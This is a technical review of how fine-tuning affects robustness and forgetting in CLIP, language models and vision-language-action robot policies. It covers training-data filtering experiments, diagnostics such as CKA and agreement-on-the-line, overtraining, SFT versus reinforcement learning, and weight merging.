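Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data. It classified 35% of sketches correctly when nothing in the training data looked much like them, and up to 69% when the data contained a duplicate.

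To test whether the similar images were responsible, the team removed them and retrained CLIP from scratch. For each test image, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. Afterward, the test images were no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's.

Removing near-copies of the images in six test sets cut 12.4 million of the 201 million training images. Accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 67.9% on ImageNet-R, and hardly changed on the others. A CLIP model trained on data filtered only for ImageNet-Sketch scored 44.8% on that test set, while the baseline trend line predicts about 14% for an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

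But the filter left most drawings in place. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the filter removed similar sketches of dogs and kept sketches of cats, cars and chairs, so CLIP could still learn what a sketch looks like.

### CLIP trained only on photographs

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed renditions as a whole style from LAION data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Depending on how strict the classifiers were, renditions made up between 7.9% and 13.9% of a deduplicated half of LAION-400M, compared with between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set.

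They then trained the same CLIP architecture on different sets of 57 million images. The photograph column averages five test sets, including ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The rendition column averages ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five styles from DomainNet.

| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
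| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 |

CLIP trained without renditions was about as good on photographs as CLIP trained with them, but roughly half as good on renditions. Some of the test sets contained images of the wrong style, and removing these widened the gap on renditions, to 17.8% without renditions in training against 39.6% with them. The proportion lost was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

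Effective robustness followed the same pattern. The model trained only on photographs had about as much as the other LAION models on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but far less on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training images. For drawings and paintings, the diversity that matters now seems to be having drawings and paintings in the training data.

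The models did learn something about renditions from photographs. Those trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

### Fading familiarity with sketches

CLIP learned about sketches partly by seeing millions of them, and fine-tuning on ImageNet then trains it almost entirely on photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch may therefore fall because it forgets a kind of image it used to see often, without losing any general ability to cope with new kinds.

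That explanation works less well for photographs. The large CLIP model also lost accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that these two sets are about as similar to ImageNet's training images as to LAION's. Training without renditions did not reduce effective robustness on these two sets. LAION may still contain more odd viewpoints and cluttered scenes than ImageNet, but neither filtering experiment tested this.

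One could test this directly by fine-tuning two of these CLIP models on ImageNet in the same way, one pretrained only on photographs and the other on the random sample. The first learned little about renditions in pretraining, so fine-tuning has little of that knowledge to erase. If the first loses a much smaller share of its accuracy on ImageNet-R than the second, the loss there is probably caused mainly by forgetting renditions. If both lose a similar share, fine-tuning is damaging something more general.

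If the problem is familiarity, adding some drawings to the fine-tuning data might fix it for drawings, but would do nothing for kinds of images that nobody thought to include.

### Tuning on the shifted test set

Measured gains can also be misleading when researchers choose a method's settings using the same shifted images on which they report its accuracy. The best of several scores is partly due to luck. More importantly, choosing settings this way relies on information about the shift that a developer usually won't have.

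Choosing the mixing coefficient α separately for each test set makes little difference with the large CLIP model. Wortsman and colleagues report results both for α = 0.5 and for the best α on each test set, and the latter are at most 1.1 points higher. However, their row of best results doesn't describe a single model, because the best α differs between test sets.

The choices of learning rate and mixing ratio matter more. Two learning rates that were almost tied on ImageNet differed by up to eight points under shift, so a team that used the shifted images to choose between them could report a large gain that a developer with only target data could not reproduce. In ImageNet-RIB, choosing the mixing ratio from the test results raised weight interpolation's score by 19 points.

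Choosing settings on shifted data can also distort comparisons between methods, because some methods benefit more from it than others. When Kumar and colleagues did this, full fine-tuning gained about twice as much as linear probing. One fairer procedure is to choose settings on one shift, such as ImageNet-R, and report accuracy only on the others.

### Warning signs in the target images

A developer with no shifted images can still measure how much fine-tuning has changed the model. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) tested whether such measurements predict forgetting. The main experiment had 48 runs of CLIP ViT-B/32, covering two target datasets (satellite images and pets), two methods (full fine-tuning and LoRA), four learning rates and three random seeds. Another 48 runs on textures and traffic signs served as a check.

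Xia measured four signals on about 200 unlabelled target images:

- CKA between the original and fine-tuned features, averaged over the network's 12 blocks.
- Embedding drift, which is one minus the cosine similarity between an image's old and new output vectors.
- The relative change in the weights.
- The change in how widely the model spreads its attention over the image.

The outcome was retention, which is CLIP's accuracy on another dataset after fine-tuning, as a percentage of its original zero-shot accuracy on that dataset. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 or −1 means that the signal orders the runs exactly by retention.

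| Signal | CIFAR-100, main runs | CIFAR-100, check runs | ImageNet-R, main runs | ImageNet-R, check runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Embedding drift | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.91 | −0.88 |
| Weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.85 | −0.83 |
| Attention change | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

CKA was just as informative after the first of six epochs, with a correlation of 0.96 in the main runs and 0.94 in the check runs. The order of the runs barely changed after that. The learning rate peaked early, and the typical run made 40% of its total weight change in the first epoch, so CKA might be less informative that early under a schedule that starts more slowly.

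In Xia's earlier study, broader attention was associated with better retention. In the larger comparison, fine-tuning broadened attention on some datasets and narrowed it on others, depending mostly on the task, so the breadth of attention is of little use for comparing different setups.

CKA is likely to be less useful in practice than one would expect from a correlation of 0.96. The highest learning rate was more than 30 times the lowest, and retention ranged from under 4% to about 100%, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer is more likely to choose between runs with similar target accuracy. Among the satellite runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, choosing by CKA gave 50% retention, choosing by embedding drift gave 57%, and choosing at random would have given 41% on average. The 48 runs also include only 16 distinct configurations, too few to establish that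 CKA is better than embedding drift or weight change.

The study is small in other ways, with two versions of one CLIP architecture and fewer than 2,000 training images per dataset. The correlation between CKA and retention doesn't establish that the change in features causes the forgetting, because a higher learning rate lowers both. Xia also scored retention with CLIP's original text vectors, so some of the loss may be a mismatch between image features and text. Mukhoti and colleagues trained new heads to avoid this problem.

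The biggest limitation is that retention mostly concerns tasks other than the one the model was fine-tuned on. Even the ImageNet-R result concerns a model fine-tuned on satellite images or pets and tested on paintings of ImageNet's classes. It does not show whether CKA can predict how accurately a model fine-tuned on ImageNet will classify paintings of those same classes.

### Losses that CKA misses

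CKA may not reliably detect the loss of robustness. Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, so their CKA with the original is exactly 1, yet probing lowered CLIP's accuracy on four ImageNet shifts by about five points in Nam and colleagues' runs. Morelli and colleagues found that two remedies with CKAs of 0.83 and 1.00 had almost the same accuracy on shifted data.

Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *When Adaptation Hurts*, found a similar problem in medical imaging. They fine-tuned MedSAM on photographs of skin lesions, then tested it on another set of skin photographs and on breast ultrasound and mammograms. MedSAM is a model that outlines a structure in a scan when given a box around it. Its encoder computes image features, and its decoder turns them into an outline.

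On the breast scans, CKA in the encoder correlated at only 0.09 with the change in performance, while CKA in the decoder correlated at 0.73. A developer who monitored only the encoder would have missed most of the damage. On the second set of skin photographs, the decoder's correlation was close to zero and the encoder's was slightly negative, so neither was much use. The team also computed CKA on the shifted scans themselves, so even the decoder result doesn't show that a developer could have detected the damage from target images alone.

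Comparing outputs instead of features would catch changes in the head. *RL's Razor* measures the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' output probabilities on inputs from the new task. In a small network trained to tell odd digits from even ones, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognising clothes. This result is again about forgetting another task. Also, CLIP's outputs on ImageNet have to change for its accuracy there to improve, so a large divergence would not necessarily mean harm.

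### Predicting shifted accuracy without labels

A stronger method is available to developers who can collect shifted images but can't label them. It relies on agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. When models' accuracies on two test sets fall on a line, their agreements often fall on nearly the same line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* adapts this idea to fine-tuned models:

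1. Fine-tune several copies of the model from different random heads and for different numbers of epochs.
2. For every pair of copies, measure agreement on target images and on the unlabelled shifted images.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. Use the line to convert each copy's labelled target accuracy into a predicted shifted accuracy.

For example, a copy with 85% accuracy on the target data has a probit of 1.04. If the line has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3, it converts this to 0.63, which corresponds to a shifted accuracy of about 74%.

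The copies need different random heads. If they differ only in the order of their training data, they agree too often on shifted images, and the method predicts too small a drop in accuracy. For linear probes of CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the method's average error was 37% of the true accuracy with different data orders and 15% with different heads.

In a broader test of CLIP probes, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2% of the true accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, 7% on FMoW's satellite images and 8% on ImageNet-V2. On household objects shown in different styles, the average error was between 10% and 14%, compared with 28% or more for a rival method based on the models' confidence. The confidence method did better on ImageNet-V2, with an error of 3%.

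If the agreements don't fall close to a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the method is unlikely to work. This check ruled out using it on iWildCam's wildlife photographs and Camelyon17's tissue slides.

The method has some gaps as a way to measure how much robustness CLIP loses in fine-tuning. It wasn't tested on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-A, where most of the loss occurs. It requires randomly initialized heads, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning that starts from the zero-shot head, which is usually the better recipe. Agreement didn't reliably predict the accuracy of zero-shot models, so the method can estimate a fine-tuned model's accuracy under shift but not how much fine-tuning lowered it. A relative error of 8% is more than five points for a model with 65% accuracy, which is larger than the gap between most of the remedies.

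Labelling a small sample of shifted images may be simpler. With 500 labelled images, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about two points. That is precise enough to detect an eight-point difference between two learning rates, but not to choose between remedies that differ by one point.

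## Does the same loss occur in language models and robot policies?

Robot policies show a loss similar to that in image models. After fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, they do a new task well in familiar scenes but much less well when the objects, background or camera change. Language models often lose other abilities during fine-tuning, but the main studies from 2025 and 2026 rarely test them on a shifted version of the target task.

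A language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions fails under distribution shift if it does badly on chemistry questions from a different source. If it gets worse at writing code, it has forgotten another task. Papers on language models often use "out-of-distribution" for both, although they usually measure only forgetting.

### Overtraining in language models

In pretraining, language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* whether more pretraining always gives a better model after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that worked best on the instruction task.

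Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining always performed better. After fine-tuning, the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint performed about as well as one with half as much pretraining. The team call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find this effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

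This differs from the image results because extra pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse at the target task too, and the other benchmarks tested different tasks.

The later OLMo checkpoints also had a lower learning rate, which could have affected the result. To rule this out, the team pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more harm to the models with more pretraining. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. For four of the six fine-tuning datasets, long pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting ordinary web text, even with the learning rate tuned for each model.

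A linear network shows how this can happen. It has two d × d weight matrices and learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise. If the noise has standard deviation γ, the error of the noisy network changes by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, learning a feature of strength 3 can lower the error by 3, while learning one of strength 1 raises it by at least 1. The network learns the weak features last, so beyond some point more pretraining raises the noisy network's error.

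Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the sensitivity to lowering the learning rate late in pretraining. They explain this through sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. For a single weight w with loss ½hw², the sharpness is h, and a gradient step at learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, w moves further from the minimum with each step, so a high learning rate keeps the model out of sharp regions and a lower one lets it enter them. Fine-tuning then starts where small changes to the weights do more damage.

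In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose rapidly once the learning rate began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, but experiments on small models support it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports less forgetting with a higher peak learning rate in pretraining and with a shorter final decay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also reports that a high pretraining learning rate reduced forgetting, even though all its models had reached the same loss on English text before fine-tuning on Spanish.

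The learning rate may not be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and still found that longer pretraining increased sensitivity. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of pretraining length.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

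Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce answers someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* compares the two methods by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on three new tasks: mathematics, science questions and tool use.

The team trained dozens of models with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, varying the settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six unrelated benchmarks. As the models improved at the new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics.

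The team explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers from the original ones. They measure this with the KL divergence on inputs from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · ln(π₀(y) / π(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer y. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Both fine-tuned models below are right 99% of the time, but one has moved much further from the original.

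| | A | B | C (wrong) | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Keeps the balance between A and B | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| Switches almost entirely to B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Reinforcement learning tends to produce the smaller change because it samples the model's own answers and rewards both A and B when they come up. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the answers in the training data, so a dataset that always uses B produces the larger change.

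For the language models, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In the small digit-recognition network, the divergence explained 96% of the variation, while changes in the features explained only about half and changes in the weights explained between 34% and 58%.

Further experiments suggest that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. In the small network, the team could calculate which correct labels required the smallest divergence, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science task, a reinforcement learning method that learned only from correct answers behaved much like one that also learned from mistakes, so learning from mistakes did not explain reinforcement learning's advantage.

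The team also proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the successful model closest to the original. However, the proof uses KL(π ‖ π₀), while the team measured KL(π₀ ‖ π). These divergences are related but not equal, so the proof does not fully explain why the measured one predicts forgetting best.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the original model still caused substantial forgetting, but generating new answers from the model being trained at the start of each epoch greatly reduced it.

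### Does supervised fine-tuning have to forget?

A lower learning rate can remove much of the difference between the methods. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use with two supervised recipes. The recipe with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.0 points lower on tool use but 9.3 points higher on the older tasks. They also repeated one of Chen and colleagues' Llama experiments and found a supervised recipe that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

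As with CLIP, choosing a recipe by target performance alone can lead to more forgetting. On the science task, the supervised recipe with the best target score was 2.2 points better on that task than one chosen for both learning and retention, but it lost 7.1 more points on the older tasks. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved clearly distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others.

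Training on the model's own answers still has some advantage. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that can see the reference answer. When both methods were tuned for learning and retention, they did about equally well on science and tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation produced a larger gain (26.7 points against 23.3) and caused less forgetting (5.4 points against 9.9).

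These results show that supervised fine-tuning can avoid severe forgetting. They are still consistent with a link between forgetting and KL divergence, since gentler fine-tuning may also keep the divergence small. They don't directly replicate the comparison in *RL's Razor*, which had already varied the settings of both methods.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case in which a model trained with reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence than a supervised one but forgot less. However, they measured the divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model. Their result is a reason to be cautious about using KL divergence as a general measure of forgetting, but it does not test the relationship between forgetting and divergence on the new task.

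Other work suggests that forgetting depends on the source and style of the training answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear classifier that even correct answers can cause forgetting if the model also learns their style.

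### Interpolating checkpoints for reasoning

Weight interpolation can help language models with mathematical reasoning. In the best-known test, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) averaged an early checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning with a later one and did not include the pretrained model.

The aim was to keep the model's answers varied. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a problem is right, and Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's Pass@4 is 94% and the second's is still 50%.

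Dang and colleagues fine-tuned small Gemma and Qwen models on mathematics problems for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@K peaked early and then fell as the models settled on a single way of solving each problem. Averaging the final and first-epoch weights equally improved Pass@1 and restored most of the lost Pass@K. On a set of competition problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint when the team sampled many answers and selected one.

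Most of these tests used the same kind of problem as the training data. In the one that came closest to testing distribution shift, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on a general collection of mathematics, science and coding questions and evaluated on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Averaging two of the model's checkpoints improved both measures. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that averaging restores robustness lost during fine-tuning.

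### How a vision-language model becomes a robot policy

A policy takes a robot's camera images and an instruction such as "wipe the whiteboard" and chooses the robot's next movement. Developers can build one from a vision-language model, which already processes images and text:

1. Add a way to output movements. OpenVLA represents them as tokens, much like words, while π0 uses an extra network called an action expert that gradually turns random noise into a movement.
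2. Train the model on many robot demonstrations so that it gives a high probability to the demonstrator's movements. The result is a vision-language-action model, or VLA.
3. Fine-tune the VLA on the target task, often with no more than 100 demonstrations.

A model can lose visual abilities before the third step. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, 2025) found that ordinary training on robot actions degraded the visual representations inherited from the vision-language model. Keeping these representations aligned with good ones during training improved performance in unfamiliar scenes.

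Step 3 can also produce misleading accuracy figures. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that OpenVLA reached 100% action accuracy during fine-tuning for a real robot arm, but further tests showed that its predictions depended only weakly on the camera image. The team had no validation set during training, so the 100% measured how well the model fitted the training demonstrations.

### Merging pretrained and fine-tuned policies

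The clearest robot evidence comes from Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025). In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, they tested a real robot arm on the target task in familiar scenes, the target task in changed scenes, and other tasks. They fine-tuned a version of π0 on about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard, and separately on about 100 of putting plates in a drying rack. The changed scenes had new objects, backgrounds and camera views.

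Policies fine-tuned with ordinary methods succeeded in about 70–80% of attempts in familiar scenes but only 30–50% on average in changed ones. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, as in WiSE-FT, raised success in changed scenes to more than 60% of attempts with plates and nearly 80% with the whiteboard. The merged policies stayed competitive in familiar scenes and did about as well as the pretrained policy on 44 other tasks.

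Mixing pretraining demonstrations into the fine-tuning data almost always helped the policy retain its performance on other tasks, but it did not always improve its performance on the target task in changed scenes. As in the replay experiment on CIFAR-10, this retention was not enough to make the policy robust on the target task.

Robot policies differ from CLIP in two ways. First, the pretrained policy often can't do the target task well, so the problem is more that fine-tuning teaches a skill that works in too few scenes than that it damages an existing skill. In the team's simulated tasks, giving the pretrained weights too large a share reduced success almost to zero. Second, a lower learning rate protects much of CLIP's robustness, but careful tuning of the learning rate and training length did not remove the policy's overfitting in simulation.

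In simulation, merging only the language-model part of the policy worked about as well as merging everything. The best result on one task came from giving the fine-tuned weights an 80% share in that part and leaving the vision encoder and action expert fully fine-tuned.

Merging helped more in changed scenes when the policy had more pretraining data. The benefit was larger for policies pretrained on about 76,000 demonstrations than for those pretrained on about 20,000, and it grew again with a still larger collection. This is consistent with the losses in ImageNet-RIB, because those losses measure how much robustness fine-tuning removes, while this comparison measures how much merging adds after fine-tuning.

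The team chose the mixing coefficient using one changed scene and tested the policy on two others, so a developer following the same procedure would need at least one changed scene.

### Visual shifts after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can help a robot policy remember other tasks better, but that does not make the policy robust to visual changes. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA and π0.5, a successor to π0, to place an object on a plate in simulation. They used supervised fine-tuning and then PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. OpenVLA succeeded 90% of the time in a familiar scene, but both policies did worse in most changed scenes.

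The team also tried adding two terms to PPO's training objective. One encourages the policy to act the same way when only the background or irrelevant objects change, and the other encourages it to act differently when the target object moves. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Change in the scene | OpenVLA, PPO | OpenVLA, with added terms | π0.5, PPO | π0.5, with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
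| New table texture | 87.0 | 94.5 | 63.5 | 80.2 |
| New lighting | 72.1 | 80.5 | 28.5 | 51.7 |
| New position of the target | 83.6 | 90.6 | 56.5 | 69.4 |
| More clutter | 68.9 | 82.4 | 36.5 | 50.2 |

The added terms helped with new lighting even though the team had not varied the lighting during training. Changes in camera angle remained difficult. In a separate experiment, π0.5 trained with camera rotations of up to 20° succeeded in 71% of attempts within that range, but in only 28% at 24° and 21% at 28°. A version of the added terms that used viewpoint changes raised success to 38% at 24° and 33% at 28°.

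These results show that fine-tuned policies are sensitive to visual changes. They don't show whether fine-tuning increased that sensitivity, because the team did not report testing the same policies on the same changes before fine-tuning.

*RL's Razor* uses a robot experiment to study the separate question of forgetting. The team fine-tuned OpenVLA to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability better than supervised fine-tuning. By contrast, an earlier study that Peng and colleagues cite found that the two methods produced policies about equally robust to visual changes.

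### Direct tests and analogies

Of the findings on image models, the one about weight interpolation has the most direct support in robots, because Yadav and colleagues used the same method and tested it on shifted versions of the target task. They say they do not fully understand why it works. In language models, there is strong evidence that the learning rate affects how much a model forgets other tasks, rather than how robust it is to shifts in the target task.

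The evidence on features is mixed. Rofin and colleagues found that a higher learning rate in fine-tuning moved a language model's features further, even when the models reached the same training loss. They measured this movement by the angles between the features' main directions because CKA was too noisy. But in the small network from *RL's Razor*, feature movement predicted forgetting only weakly. Neither study tested the mismatch between features and head that defines feature distortion.

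The theory of a poorly placed head also fits language models badly, because they usually keep their pretrained output layer during fine-tuning. A robot policy with a new action expert fits the theory better. Yadav and colleagues froze the language-model part of a policy and trained the rest, and the resulting policy generalised less well than one produced by merging. But they also trained the vision encoder, so the test was not equivalent to linear probing.

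It is also unclear how much information these models lose. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the forgetting appeared on tasks that required written answers, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. The model may still have the knowledge but struggle to express it. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) traces robot failures under visual changes mainly to shifts in how the model represents space, and proposes correcting them with a small adjustment to the visual features. If a small adjustment is enough, much of the useful information must have survived.

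These studies of language models and robot policies report raw scores and don't fit a baseline, so the concept of effective robustness applies to them only by analogy. Fitting a baseline for language models would require many models trained on the same set of questions.
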